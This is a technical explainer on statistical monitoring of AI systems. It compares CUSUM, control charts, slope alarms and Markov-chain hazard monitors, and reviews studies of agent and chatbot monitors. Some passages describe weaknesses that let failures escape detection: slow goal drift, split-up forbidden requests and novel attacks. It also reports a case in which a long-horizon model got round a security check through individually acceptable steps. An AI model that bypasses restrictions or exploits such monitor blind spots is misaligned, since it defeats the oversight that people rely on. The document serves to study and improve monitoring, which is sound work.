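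Lorden's result also gives an approximate minimum delay:

minimum delay ≈ ln γ / D

Here γ is the in-control run length and D is the average evidence per observation after the change, which is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two distributions in nats. For a step of δ standard deviations, D equals δ²/2. Halving the step therefore roughly quadruples the delay, but making false alarms ten times rarer adds only a fixed number of observations to it.

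The formula is accurate only when false alarms are extremely rare. At ordinary false-alarm rates, it is a rough guide and not a strict minimum. For example, for a step of one standard deviation and one false alarm in 930 days, it gives a detection delay of 13.7 days, but the CUSUM takes 10.4 days on average.

The assumptions matter more for AI monitoring. *Quickest Change-Point Detection*, a review by Polunchenko, Sokolov and Du (2013), covers four formulations of the problem, all with known distributions before and after the change. *Change-point detection for Lévy processes* notes that Moustakides's proof requires observations to be independent and identically distributed on each side of the change. A step of known size meets that condition, but a ramp doesn't because the violation rate changes every day. The theorem therefore doesn't establish whether CUSUM detects a ramp sooner than a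 rate alarm does. Determining that requires calculating run lengths under linear drift.

### The trend rule

Quality engineers have also tried to detect trends without fitting a line. In 1956 the Western Electric Company published a handbook with four rules for reading a control chart. A process needs investigating if one point is more than three standard deviations from the centre line, if two out of three consecutive points are more than two away on the same side, if four out of five are more than one away on the same side, or if eight in a row are on the same side. The handbook also described a trend as a series of points without a change of direction, but none of the four rules tested for such a series.

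In 1984, Lloyd S. Nelson published a list of eight tests, including a trend rule that fires when six points in a row steadily rise or steadily fall. It is a very simple rate alarm because it needs no baseline, standard deviation or fitted line.

Its false-alarm rate is easy to calculate. If six independent readings come from the same continuous distribution, every order is equally likely, and there are 6! = 720 orders. One is steadily rising and one is steadily falling, so the chance of a false alarm at any position is

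2/6! = 2/720 = 1/360

False alarms of this kind sometimes come in clusters, because a run of six has a one in seven chance of continuing to a seventh point. If each run is counted once, a new false alarm begins about every 420 readings. If only rises matter, as with a violation rate, the chance of a false alarm at each position halves to 1 in 720.

The rule uses only the order of the readings, so it ignores much of the information in them. In the running example, day-to-day noise is much larger than the daily rise, so six readings in rising order are rare even on the ramp. With normal noise, the chance is roughly 1 in 140 on any given day, so the rule would probably not trigger before the breach.

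Adding the trend rule to an ordinary control chart also increases false alarms. A chart with limits on both sides has a false alarm about once every 370 readings. If the trend rule adds one every 420 readings, and the two rarely coincide, the combined chart has one about every 200. *New Sensitizing Runs Rules for Shewhart type Control Charts with Applications* (Antzoulakos and Rakitzis, 2010) reports an earlier calculation that the four Western Electric rules together cut the average number of readings before a false alarm from 370 to about 95.

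They also compared several rules after adjusting them to the same in-control run length. One of their rules signals after three points beyond a limit, with at most two others in between, all on the same side of the centre line. At an in-control run length of 370, it detects a one-standard-deviation step in 15.5 readings on average, while the ordinary three-sigma limit takes 43.9. At an in-control run length of about 95, it takes 9.3 readings and the full Western Electric set takes 9.2, so the extra rules add almost nothing for a step of that size. CUSUM takes 10.4 readings but gives about a fifth as many false alarms as the Western Electric set.

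Knoth (2021), in *Another look at synthetic-type control charts*, examined newer rules of this type, which signal when two unusual readings occur close together. EWMA detected a one-standard-deviation step faster than all of them at an in-control run length of 500. Some of these charts had earned a good reputation in tests where the change was present from the first reading, because they start as if one unusual reading had already occurred and need only one more. The advantage disappears when the change comes later, as it usually would in a deployed system.

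### Drift detectors for data streams

Machine-learning researchers adapted these ideas for classifiers that process a continuous stream of data, and four detectors became standard. They detect concept drift, a change in the relation between inputs and correct answers that raises the classifier's error rate.

The Page–Hinkley test is a CUSUM that uses the average of all scores so far in place of a fixed baseline. It fires when the running total has risen far enough above its lowest point.

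The Drift Detection Method (DDM), from 2004, tracks the overall error rate p and its standard error s since monitoring began, and records their values when p + s is at its lowest. It gives a warning when p + s reaches the recorded p plus twice the recorded s, and declares drift at three times the recorded s. At the warning level, the system starts saving examples, and at the drift level it trains a new classifier on them. Because DDM averages over the whole history, it detects drift more slowly after a long stable period. In the running example, without noise, it would declare drift on day 14 of the ramp if the ramp followed 100 stable days, but on day 19 if it followed a stable year.

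The Early Drift Detection Method (EDDM), from 2006, is designed to detect gradual change and measures the number of examples between one error and the next. If the violation rate rises from 2% to 5%, the average gap falls from 50 prompts to 20. EDDM adds two standard deviations to the average gap and divides the result by its highest past value. It usually issues a warning when this ratio falls below 0.95 and signals drift when it falls below 0.90.

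ADWIN (adaptive windowing, 2007) keeps a window of recent scores and repeatedly splits it into an older and a newer part. If the two averages differ by more than chance would explain, it drops the older scores. The window grows while behaviour is stable and shrinks after a change, so the detector updates its own baseline.

Open-source libraries such as River and MOA still include these detectors, mainly for deciding when to retrain a model on recent data. DDM and EDDM require each answer to be marked right or wrong, as in a graded test set, and live conversations often lack those marks.

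### Recent uses on language models

Two studies from 2026 apply CUSUM to the output of language models. Itkin treats the start of a hallucination as a step change in the distribution of each token's features. These features provide an estimated 3.5 nats of evidence per token. With one false alarm per 100 tokens, Lorden's formula gives a minimum detection delay of ln 100 / 3.5, or about 1.3 tokens. The formula is reliable only when false alarms are much rarer, so 1.3 is an order-of-magnitude estimate.

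The real detectors were far slower. A linear classifier that judged each token separately took 31 tokens to fire on the hallucinations it caught. A recurrent neural network, which carries information forward from earlier tokens and so acts as a learned CUSUM, took 11 to 13. A conventional CUSUM that assumed normally distributed features took about 41, because the assumption was badly wrong and the chart mostly accumulated noise.

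Accumulation explains only a small part of the improvement. Replacing the linear classifier with a non-linear one, which still judged each token separately, cut the delay by 12.9 tokens. Adding CUSUM to that classifier cut it by another 4.5. The recurrent network's further gain was within the noise. The non-linear classifier without accumulation caught 40% of hallucinations, while the fastest detector caught only 24%, so some of the fastest detector's speed may come from catching only the easier cases. Hallucinated passages lasted about 11 tokens on average, so even an alarm delayed by 11 tokens would often come after the passage had ended.

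Dubey (2026), in *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures*, monitors AI agents through their telemetry, the record of what an agent wrote, which tools it used, what the tools returned and how uncertain its word choices were. A small network trained on successful runs predicts the telemetry of the next step, and the size of its error is called the "surprise". A CUSUM adds up the surprise separately for the text, the uncertainty and the actions. The alarm fires when any of the three totals exceeds a limit that Dubey set from other successful runs.

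Accumulation needs time to work. In Dubey's 1,002 runs with deliberately introduced faults, the monitor detected more failures than a method that judged each step separately. The difference was 9 percentage points when at most three steps remained after the fault began, 14 points with four to eight steps, and 40 points with nine or more. But in an outside collection of 771 failed runs, 61% ended within three steps of the first error, and the monitor detected only about 5% of the failures at its chosen false-alarm setting.

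The monitor also missed slow changes of goal, which accumulation ought to catch. Surprise measures the difference between a step and a prediction based on the steps just before it. If an agent drifts slowly, each step looks much like the last and the surprise stays small. The prediction is a moving baseline, so the score removes the slow departure before a CUSUM can accumulate it. The monitor detected abrupt changes of goal more easily, at rates of 66% to 86% in four of the five sets of runs that contained them.

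Simple checks on the results did better than the statistical monitor in one direct comparison. Dubey recalculated each run's stated total from the tool results the agent had received. The checks caught 60% of failures with no false alarms in 63 successful runs, while the monitor caught 54% and raised 11 false alarms. The checks work only on tasks whose answers a program can verify, so they wouldn't replace a monitor for open-ended work.

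### When the baseline is missing

Advocates of rate alarms can reply that all of these charts depend on a trustworthy baseline, which many teams don't have. CUSUM is sensitive to even a small error in the baseline. Suppose the team in the running example believes the stable violation rate is 2% when it is really 2.22%. The error is half a standard deviation, so the average daily excess equals the allowance k, and the chart has a false alarm about every 38 days instead of every 930. With an error of 0.11 percentage points, it has one about every 139 days.

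It takes time to measure the baseline that accurately. The average of 16 stable days has a standard error of 0.11 points, and reducing it to 0.04 takes 100 days. A slope alarm, by contrast, can operate as soon as its window is full.

A baseline calibrated on one language model can fail badly on another. Dubey calibrated a monitor on agents using one model and applied it to agents using another, with matching tasks and tools. It ranked failed runs above successful ones only 53% of the time, barely better than guessing, and raised false alarms on 75% of successful runs. After recalibration on the new model, the ranking was correct 89% of the time. A team that changes models every few months would have to collect a new set of successful runs each time. Xie likewise points to work on multi-agent systems, where a fixed baseline may be inadequate because the agents learn and their inputs adapt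 to them.

Statisticians have partial answers. ADWIN builds its own baseline, although a slow enough ramp can become part of it. Most research fixes the false-alarm rate for a known baseline and then minimises the detection delay. In *Sequential Change-Point Detection When Unknown Parameters Are Present in the Pre-Change Distribution*, Mei (2006) instead fixes the delay for a known state after the change and then minimises false alarms across the possible baselines. This suits a team that knows what rate it can't accept but doesn't know the usual rate. In the running example, the team could require detection within, say, three days of a jump to 5%, and then make false alarms as rare as possible whether the usual rate is 1%, 2% or 3%.

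## The case for judging the present state and the next action

In the running example, 20 violations in 1,000 prompts is the normal daily rate, so neither a rate alarm nor a CUSUM should fire. That may be tolerable if the violations are rude replies. But if each one is an AI agent emailing customer records to a stranger, an alarm on the daily total can't prevent any of the 20. To prevent them, the monitor has to identify which agent is about to send the records.

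Supporters of the third position therefore ask how likely a violation is from here. Statisticians call the chance that an event happens at the next step, given that it hasn't happened yet, the hazard. Li, Krishnan and Padman (2025), in *Time-To-Inconsistency*, define it for conversations. If T is the turn on which a model first fails, the hazard at turn t is

h(t) = P(T = t | T ≥ t, the conversation so far)

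A hazard can be high without rising. If an agent has a 10% chance of a violation at every step, the slope of its hazard is zero, yet the chance of a violation within five steps is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%.

Agents may also fail too quickly for a trend to form. Most of the failed runs in Dubey's outside collection ended within three steps of the first error, and a slope fitted to three points is nearly useless. An agent that has read a confidential file needs only one more action to leak it. A monitor that checks each proposed action before it takes effect can prevent the leak without any earlier warning.

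Li and colleagues found some support for focusing on the latest step. They analysed 36,951 turns from conversations in which nine models answered a question correctly and then faced up to eight follow-up prompts designed to make them change their answer. A large shift in meaning from one prompt to the next sharply raised the risk that a model would change its answer, but a large total shift since the start lowered it. The second result may be partly an artefact, because the total grows with every turn, so only conversations in which the model has already kept its answer for several turns can have a large total.

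### A three-state example

Suppose an agent is "safe" until it reads confidential data, "exposed" after that, and "violated" once it sends the data outside the organisation. Records of past runs give the chance of each next state:

| Current state | Safe next | Exposed next | Violated next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Exposed | 0 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Violated | 0 | 0 | 1 |

This is a Markov chain, a model in which the chance of each next state depends only on the current one. "Violated" is an absorbing state, which means the agent can't leave it, because a sent email can't be taken back.

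An exposed agent has a 17% chance (0.7⁵) of avoiding a violation for five steps, so its chance of committing one is 83%. For an agent that starts safe, the calculation goes one step at a time. At each step, the new probability of being exposed is 0.2 times the old probability of being safe plus 0.7 times the old probability of being exposed. The probability of a violation grows by 0.3 times the old probability of being exposed.

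| Step | Safe | Exposed | Violated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.800 | 0.200 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.640 | 0.300 | 0.060 |
| 3 | 0.512 | 0.338 | 0.150 |
| 4 | 0.410 | 0.339 | 0.251 |
| 5 | 0.328 | 0.319 | 0.353 |

The safe agent's chance of a violation within five steps is 35%. If P is the first table written as a matrix, this is the entry in the "safe" row and "violated" column of P⁵. The monitor can store these values in advance and look them up as the agent works.

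With a limit of 50%, the alarm fires as soon as the agent reads confidential data. The violation follows 3.3 steps later on average (1/0.3), but 30% of the time it is the next action. Unlike a time-to-threshold forecast, the calculation doesn't extend a trend.

### Five risk levels for AI agents

Dhodapkar and Pishori's *SafetyDrift* applies this method to agents doing office and technical work. The state combines data sensitivity (five levels, from none to credentials), tool power (four levels, from read-only to network access) and reversibility (three levels). Data sensitivity and tool power are recorded as the highest levels reached so far in the run, so the current state includes some of the agent's history.

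Twelve rules sort the 60 combinations into five risk levels: safe, mild, elevated, critical and violated. For example, reading sensitive data is mild, and reading credentials is elevated. Taking an irreversible action over the network after accessing sensitive data or credentials is violated. An agent that has only read a sensitive file can therefore go from mild to violated in one step.

To estimate the probabilities, Dhodapkar and Pishori gave 40 tasks to an agent based on Claude Sonnet, a language model from Anthropic, in a simulated environment. They ran each task about nine times and collected 357 traces, or step-by-step records. Of these, 285 traces supplied 2,375 transitions:

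| Current level | Safe next | Mild next | Elevated next | Critical next | Violated next |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 0.54 | 0.32 | 0.14 | – | – |
| Mild | – | 0.74 | 0.13 | 0.00 | 0.13 |
| Elevated | – | – | 0.81 | 0.12 | 0.07 |
| Critical | – | – | – | 0.93 | 0.07 |

Oddly, a violation within five steps is more likely from the mild level (46.3%) than from the critical level (29.5%). This is because mild states came disproportionately from communication tasks, which always ended in a violation, while critical states came from every kind of task. Dhodapkar and Pishori therefore fitted a separate chain to each of four task categories.

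| Task category | Runs | Runs with a violation | Chance of a violation within five steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research and communication | 100 | 100 | 85.1% from mild, 96.9% from elevated |
| Data handling | 100 | 80 | 56–67% from any level |
| System administration | 90 | 4 | Below 5% from any level |
| Code debugging | 67 | 2 | Below 5% from any level |

The paper defines a "point of no return" as a state from which the chance of a violation within five steps exceeds 85%. Only communication tasks have such states, and the mild level barely exceeds that threshold. The name is too strong, since a person could still stop the agent at that point.

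Dhodapkar and Pishori also conclude that every agent will eventually commit a violation if nobody supervises it. This follows from their model having no state for finishing the task, so an agent at the critical level can only stay there or commit a violation. Of the 357 actual runs, 171 ended without a violation. The five-step probabilities are also too high near the end of a task, because they assume that the agent takes five more steps.

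### The test against an LLM judge

The remaining 72 traces, 38 of which contained a violation, were the test set. Dhodapkar and Pishori compared their monitor with simple keyword rules and with an LLM judge, a language model that decides whether an action is a violation.

| Monitor | Violations detected | False alarms on safe runs |
|---|---|---|
| Markov chain for each task category | 94.7% | 11.8% |
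| LLM judge, current action only | 52.6% | 38.2% |
| LLM judge, with the three most recent actions | 57.9% | 47.1% |
| Keyword rules | 44.7% | 55.9% |

The Markov monitor detected 36 of 38 violations (95%) and raised false alarms in 4 of 34 safe runs (12%). Its alarms came 3.7 steps before the violation on average. The samples are small, so both rates are imprecise, with 95% confidence intervals of 83–99% for detection and 5–27% for false alarms.

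A much simpler rule, flagging every communication and data-handling run and no others, would probably have done as well as the monitor. If the test set has the same mix of tasks as the full collection, it contains 20 communication runs, all with violations, and 20 data-handling runs, 16 of them with violations. The rule would then catch 36 of the 38 violations and raise 4 false alarms on the 34 safe runs, the same results as the monitor. The test therefore provides no clear evidence that tracking the agent's state improves detection once the type of task is known. Tracking could still improve the timing of alarms, since an alarm when an agent opens a sensitive file is more useful than one at the start of every email task.

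The labels are another weakness, because the same rules define both the monitor's states and the violations it has to predict. These rules depend mostly on which tool the agent used, not on what it sent. An agent that removed all personal details before emailing a summary could still count as a violator, and a judge that approved the email would be marked wrong. Dhodapkar and Pishori acknowledge that this may have inflated the violation rate in communication tasks. They also split the data by run rather than by task, so the test set probably contains other runs of tasks in the training set. How well the monitor would do on unfamiliar tasks is unknown.

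### Conversations with a running risk score

A chatbot user can split a forbidden request into questions that each look harmless. In *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems*, Mishra, Chukkapalli and Naik (2026) call this kind of failure conversational risk accumulation. Their monitor tracks how far the conversation has moved from its original purpose, how much sensitive information the model has disclosed about each person or organisation, and how quickly the model's refusals are declining. The last measure is itself a slope, calculated over six turns by default, so in a short conversation it reacts late.

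The monitor was tested on 1,200 artificial conversations with eight user turns each. Half were harmful, and each of those had a harmless counterpart on the same topic. A hand-weighted average of the three measures ranked a harmful conversation above a harmless one only 60% of the time. A small neural network that processed these and a few other measures, such as reply length, turn by turn did so 99% of the time.

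When Mishra and colleagues repeated the test with paraphrased sentences, the network's score fell to 83%, which suggests it had partly learned the original wording. False alarms rose from 1% to 43% with the alarm limit set to catch 90% of harmful conversations. A version trained to ignore differences between types of attack scored 92% on both sets.

The network also ranked the attack above the ordinary chat in 92% of pairings between 750 attacks written by people and 222 ordinary chats. But with the alarm limit carried over from the artificial data, it caught only 21% of the attacks. A team would therefore need some real conversations to set the limit, even if it trained the monitor on artificial ones.

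### Sequences of actions in long-running agents

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that the company paused limited internal use of a model designed to work alone for long periods, after the model took unwanted actions that earlier tests hadn't revealed. In one case, the model got round a security check through a series of steps that could each look acceptable.

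OpenAI then built a monitor that reviews the whole sequence of actions for signs that the model is bypassing a restriction. The monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who decides whether to continue. OpenAI tested it by recreating a small number of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught "considerably more" of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be low severity. However, OpenAI didn't publish a detection rate or a false-alarm rate, and the model didn't necessarily repeat its earlier behaviour in the replays. The case is good evidence that checks on single actions can miss a dangerous sequence, but it provides little evidence of how reliably a sequence monitor catches one.

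OpenAI made the first version deliberately cautious and has since adjusted it to interrupt less often. Interruptions can keep an agent from completing its tasks. *ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025) used a Markov chain to monitor a simulated household agent that, without a monitor, behaved unsafely in 41% of tasks and completed 59%. Stopping the agent whenever its estimated chance of staying safe fell below 90% cut unsafe behaviour to 3%, but the agent then completed only 10% of tasks. Adding a warning to the agent's prompt instead cut unsafe behaviour to 14%, and the agent completed 48% of tasks.

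### What the approach needs

A rate alarm needs only a series of scores, but to judge an agent's state, a team needs records of runs that went wrong and usually has to decide where each failure began. *Monitoring Web Agents Without Internal Signals* (2026), for example, treats a run as failing from the first critical error that the agent doesn't correct.

In *PrefixGuard*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2026) train a monitor on the final outcome of each run, so they don't need to label individual steps. The monitor learns to estimate the chance of failure within a chosen number of further steps. When the alarm threshold was set to give false alarms on 10% of successful runs, the monitor detected between 56% and 93% of failed runs across four collections of agent tasks. When it predicted further ahead, it gave earlier warnings but sometimes missed more failures. These were failures to complete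 a task. Policy violations might be harder to learn from outcomes because they can occur in runs that succeed.

The states also have to keep the same meaning over time. If a team gives its agents a new tool, someone has to assign the tool a risk level and collect new runs. Dhodapkar and Pishori predicted the next state correctly 66% of the time with 35 runs and 72% with 178, and accuracy levelled off at about 74% with more runs. Each major change might therefore require a couple of hundred new runs.

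The monitor needs access to every step the agent takes and, to prevent harm, the power to pause it. A company that buys an agent as a finished service may have neither.

### The Markov assumption

A Markov chain treats two agents in the same state alike, whatever they did earlier. Wang and colleagues name this assumption as a main threat to the validity of their results. Dhodapkar and Pishori's data contradict it. Their predictions of the next state were 75.3% accurate from the current state alone, 81.6% with the previous state added, and 83.6% with the one before that as well.

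The time already spent in a state can matter too. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026) reports a simulated patience test in which agents had to wait without eating. The hazard, meaning the chance that an agent still waiting would give in at a given moment, was low and mostly flat for GPT-4o-mini. It was highest in the first two or three minutes for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, while for Llama 3.1 8B it peaked early and rose again after minute 14. A single fixed probability of giving in would fit only GPT-4o-mini's pattern.

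The usual reply is to include the relevant history in the state, as Dhodapkar and Pishori do with the most sensitive data accessed so far. They also built a monitor that remembered the previous state, and its detection and false-alarm rates were identical to those of the monitor without that memory. The identical rates are less reassuring than they seem, because the task category alone could explain both sets of results.

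Huang and colleagues provide a better test of the Markov assumption. Their monitor drops it and carries a summary of the run forward from step to step. It ranked risky moments better than a simpler model without this memory on two collections of tasks and worse on the other two, always by less than 2.5 percentage points. The assumption may therefore do little harm when predicting failure, at least on these tasks.

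### Rare events and new kinds of failure

Some violations are too rare for a team to estimate their probability. Wang and colleagues collected 30 runs per task. If none contains a violation, the true rate could still be as high as 9.5%, at 95% confidence. They partly compensate by adding one imaginary observation to every transition that is possible in principle, so none is estimated to have zero probability. They calculated that a formal guarantee that the household estimates are within 10 percentage points of the true values would take between 530 and 100,000 runs.

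The rarity of violations also makes most alarms false. More than half of Dhodapkar and Pishori's test runs contained a violation. If only 2% did, as in the running example, the same detection and false-alarm rates would produce about 19 correct alarms and 116 false ones in 1,000 runs. The false-alarm rate also depends on the limit chosen. When Wang and colleagues applied their method to a simulated self-driving car, intervening when the chance of staying safe fell below 30% caused no false alarms. A limit of 50% caused false alarms in 75% of safe drives, and a limit of 70% caused them in all safe drives.

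For a few actions that could be very harmful, a team can avoid the estimation problem by requiring human approval every time, however unlikely harm seems. But this works only for actions someone has thought to list.

A monitor trained on known failures may not recognise new ones. Mishra and colleagues trained their network on two types of attack at a time and tested it on a third. It ranked every conversation correctly when the unfamiliar attack gradually wore down the model's refusals. When the attack split up a forbidden request, it was right 45% of the time. When the attack pieced together information about a person, it scored every harmless conversation as riskier than every harmful one. The one success favours rate alarms, since Mishra and colleagues attribute it to the slope of refusals, which doesn't depend on the topic.

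Training only on successful runs removes the need for examples of failure, but it doesn't solve the problem. Dubey's monitor was trained this way, and on failures that weren't deliberately caused, its rankings were right only 31% to 42% of the time, which is worse than guessing.

A language model that reads the whole conversation may be better at detecting unfamiliar attacks. In Mishra and colleagues' tests, GPT-4o-mini perfectly separated harmful from harmless artificial conversations without special training. On human-written attacks, the safety classifier Qwen3Guard ranked 99.7% of pairs correctly, though Llama Guard 3 ranked only 70% correctly. These models had the full transcript, which makes the task easier than predicting what an agent will do next. Huang and colleagues asked a DeepSeek model to judge from unfinished runs whether an agent would fail within three steps, and it did no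 better than a simple statistical anomaly detector.

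## Which method detects a steady drift first

A steady drift should suit a rate alarm better than any other kind of change, because the slope stays the same for weeks. Calculation can also largely settle which method detects this kind of change first. In the running example, the violation rate starts at 2% and rises by 0.1 points a day, while one day's score has a standard deviation (σ) of 0.44 points. The ratio of the daily rise to σ, written β, is therefore 0.226, and most of the results below depend on it.

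### How differencing amplifies noise

When daily scores are independent, the variance of any weighted sum of them is σ² times the sum of the squared weights. Today's score minus yesterday's has weights of 1 and −1, so its variance is 2σ². The change in that change, which is the simplest measure of acceleration, is

xₜ − 2xₜ₋₁ + xₜ₋₂

The second difference has weights 1, −2 and 1, so its variance is (1 + 4 + 1)σ², or 6σ². In the running example, the standard deviation is 0.63 points for the first difference and 1.08 points for the second, both much larger than the 0.1-point drift they are meant to reveal.

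A daily rise of 0.1 points means one more violation per 1,000 prompts. The count rises by at least one on about 47% of days when there is no drift and about 53% of days on the ramp, so anyone who reacts to daily rises will react almost as often without drift as with it.

Fitting a line or a quadratic to more days reduces the noise in the estimated slope or second derivative. The variance of a fitted slope is σ² divided by the sum of the squared distances of the days from their midpoint, which is n(n² − 1)/12 for n consecutive days. The variance of a fitted quadratic coefficient is σ² divided by the sum of squares of the part of t² that a straight line can't reproduce, which is n(n² − 1)(n² − 4)/180. The second derivative is twice this coefficient, so its variance is four times as large, or 720σ²/[n(n² − 1)(n² − 4)].

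| Quantity estimated from n days | Variance | Effect of doubling n |
|---|---|---|
| Average level | σ²/n | Divides variance by 2 |
| Slope | 12σ²/(n(n² − 1)) | Divides it by about 8 |
| Second derivative | 720σ²/(n(n² − 1)(n² − 4)) | Divides it by about 32 |

The slope formula gives 2σ² with n = 2, and the last formula gives 6σ² with n = 3, the same values as the simple differences. Long windows can make both kinds of estimate usable, but an early-warning system has to wait for the data to fill them.

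### The running example, detector by detector

A simple way to compare detectors is to remove the noise from the scores and find the first day each detector's statistic reaches its limit. The action threshold and the control limit need no further calculation. The slope alarms use a limit of three standard errors.

The CUSUM here has k = 0.5 and h = 4.77, which gives a false alarm about once in 740 days, the same rate as the upper control limit. The daily excess first exceeds the allowance of 0.5σ on day 3. The running total is 0.2 that day, then 0.6, 1.2, 2.1, 3.1 and 4.5, and it passes h on day 9, when it reaches 6.0.

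The last detector is a trend score that takes the baseline and the start date as known. It multiplies the departure on day j by j, adds the results, and divides by the standard deviation of the sum. Its expected value after n days is

β√(1² + 2² + … + n²)

That is 2.7 on day 7 and 3.2 on day 8.

| Detector | Day it reaches its limit | Days left before 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Action threshold (5%) | 30 | 0 |
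| Control limit (3.33%) | 14 | 16 |
| Slope, using ramp days only | 13 | 17 |
| Slope over the last 13 days | 12 | 18 |
| Acceleration over the last 60 days | 12 | 18 |
| Slope over the last 30 days | 10 | 20 |
| CUSUM | 9 | 21 |
| Trend score with known baseline | 8 | 22 |

Every statistical method detects the drift more than two weeks before the action threshold does, and the methods differ from one another by less than a week. Any noise-based limit therefore provides most of the benefit that people might credit to a rate alarm.

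The 30-day slope does surprisingly well, although its estimate lags far behind the true rate. On day 10 it shows a rise of only 0.028 points a day, but its standard error is just 0.009, so the estimate is already large enough to trigger the alarm. Twenty of the 30 scores come from before the ramp and act as a baseline. The acceleration alarm relies even more on stable history, because it detects the bend where the flat stretch ends. A team with two months of stable scores could use them to set up a CUSUM, which fires three days earlier.

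### What the baseline is worth

The slope detects the drift later than the trend score because it gives negative weights to the older days in its window. In a 13-day window, the weights run from −6 for the oldest day to +6 for the newest. On the ramp, the slope subtracts the older days' scores even though they are already above the baseline, while the trend score gives every day a positive weight.

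The cost is easy to calculate. After n days of ramp, the squared weights add up to about n³/3 when the baseline is known and n³/12 when it isn't. Setting each score equal to three standard errors gives

known baseline: n³ ≈ 27/β²
unknown baseline: n³ ≈ 108/β²

With β = 0.226, detection takes 8.1 days if the baseline is known and 12.8 days if it isn't. Whatever the speed of the drift, the second time is longer by a factor of the cube root of 4, or about 1.59, so knowing the baseline shortens the wait by more than a third.

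This advantage depends on an accurate baseline. If the assumed baseline is half a standard deviation too low, the eight-day trend score starts 1.3 standard errors too high. The error doesn't affect the slope, because the slope's weights add up to zero.

By the same formulas, using eight times as many prompts cuts σ² to an eighth, so n³ also falls to an eighth and the delay halves. With 8,000 prompts a day, the trend score reaches its limit on day 4 instead of day 8, and the slope from ramp days alone reaches its limit on day 7 instead of day 13.

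Extra prompts shorten the delay more for the ordinary control limit. The ramp reaches that limit after 3/β days, which is proportional to σ, so four times as many prompts halve the delay. With 8,000 prompts, the ramp passes the control limit on day 5, two days before the slope alarm and on the same day as the CUSUM. The two formulas, 3/β and the cube root of 108/β², both give 12 days when β is 0.25. If the daily rise is more than a quarter of a standard deviation, a slope alarm without baseline data takes longer than a limit on single readings. In the running example, the daily rise is just under a quarter of a standard deviation.

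### Why the average alarm comes earlier

The dates in the comparison are approximate, and the detectors don't all have the same false-alarm rate. Overlapping windows make false alarms cluster, so a 13-day slope with a limit of three standard errors starts a new false alarm only about once in 1,000 days. If the slope alarm were allowed one every 740 days, like the control limit, its limit could drop to about 2.9 standard errors and it would detect the drift about a day sooner. The trend score would raise too many false alarms in practice, because nobody knows when the drift started and searching over possible start dates adds false alarms unless the limit is raised. Any limit between 3.3 and 3.8 standard errors would move its detection date to day 9, the same as the CUSUM's.

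On a real ramp, noise can trigger an alarm earlier than the noise-free calculation predicts. This helps the control chart most, because each reading has new noise. The chart's chance of firing is 8% on day 7 and 23% on day 10. Combining the daily chances puts its average alarm on day 10, four days before the true rate passes the limit. Successive slope estimates share most of their data, so each new day adds less chance of an alarm. A rough calculation that allows for this overlap puts both the 13-day and the 30-day slope alarms at day 10 or 11 on average, so the rate alarm loses its small lead over the control limit.

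Theory also supports CUSUM but leaves some gaps. *Surveillance of a simple linear regression* (Krieger, Pollak and Yakir, 2003) notes that an extensive literature on sequential detection assumes an abrupt change. Their *Detecting a change in regression* lets the departure from normal follow a more general curve over time. It derives a lower bound on the average delay for a given in-control run length and proves that CUSUM attains it to first order. This extends the case for CUSUM beyond steps, though presumably only for a CUSUM designed around the expected curve, not the standard one with k = 0.5. A first-order result also doesn't rule out differences of a few days, which is the size of the differences here.

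### Short windows and alarms that clear themselves

A team that wants to detect the drift sooner might choose a 7-day slope. With that window, three standard errors equal 0.25 points a day, two and a half times the ramp's slope, so the expected statistic never reaches the limit. The chance of an alarm on any given day is about 4%. Over the whole climb to 5%, the chance of at least one alarm is roughly even, or somewhat higher because daily counts vary more as the rate rises. Any alarm would be mostly due to random variation, and would be as likely in the fourth week as in the second.

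Steps cause a different problem. Suppose the violation rate jumps from 2% to 5% and stays there. If m of the last 13 days come after the jump, the expected slope is

3 × m(13 − m)/2 ÷ 182

in points a day, where 182 is the sum of the squared weights.

| Days since the jump | True violation rate | Expected 13-day slope (limit 0.098) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 0.099 |
| 2 | 5% | 0.18 |
| 6 | 5% | 0.35 |
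| 12 | 5% | 0.099 |
| 13 | 5% | 0 |

The alarm starts on the day of the jump and clears itself on day 13, although the violation rate is still just as high. An operator who opened the dashboard in the third week would see a normal slope. A control chart would keep signalling on nearly every reading, and a CUSUM total would keep growing.

Smaller jumps may never trigger the slope alarm. The expected slope peaks when about half the window comes after the jump, and if the jump is less than 0.85 points, even that peak stays below the limit. Noise could still set off the alarm if the jump is only slightly smaller than 0.85 points, but the alarm would probably miss a move from 2% to 2.44%. Accumulating charts detect a move of that size in about ten days.

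Averages over a window have a similar trade-off between speed and noise. In *A Critique of a Variety of "Memory-Based" Process Monitoring Methods*, Knoth, Woodall and colleagues (2021) calculated which moving average detects each size of step soonest when false alarms come once in 370 readings. The best window shrinks as the step grows, from 76 readings for a step of 0.2σ to 9 for 1σ and 3 for 2σ. For the two designs they examined across a range of steps, an EWMA chart detected every step at least as quickly as a moving average.

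### Comparisons at equal false-alarm rates

Since at least the 1980s, statisticians have calculated how control charts perform on ramps. Bissell (1984) pointed out in *The Performance of Control Charts and Cusums Under Linear Trend* that run lengths were well documented for steps, but that real faults often develop gradually. The paper gives run lengths for linear trends.

*Evaluation of control charts under linear trend* (Aerne, Champ and Rigdon, 1991) made a broader comparison that included control charts with and without extra rules, CUSUM and EWMA. Knoth reproduces many of its results in the documentation for a statistics package, in *Compute ARLs of Shewhart control charts with and without runs rules* and *Compute ARLs of EWMA control charts under drift* (ARL stands for average run length). The charts detect movement in either direction and give a false alarm about once every 465 readings.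 The table converts the drifts into the units of the running example and gives the average number of readings before an alarm.

| Drift per reading | Points a day | Days from 2% to 5% | Single-reading limit | With the four-of-five rule | EWMA (λ = 0.133) | EWMA (λ = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01σ | 0.004 | 678 | 96.0 | 73.3 | 54.2 | 71.2 |
| 0.032σ | 0.014 | 214 | 44.2 | 34.0 | 26.4 | 32.7 |
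| 0.1σ | 0.044 | 68 | 19.1 | 15.5 | 13.1 | 14.6 |
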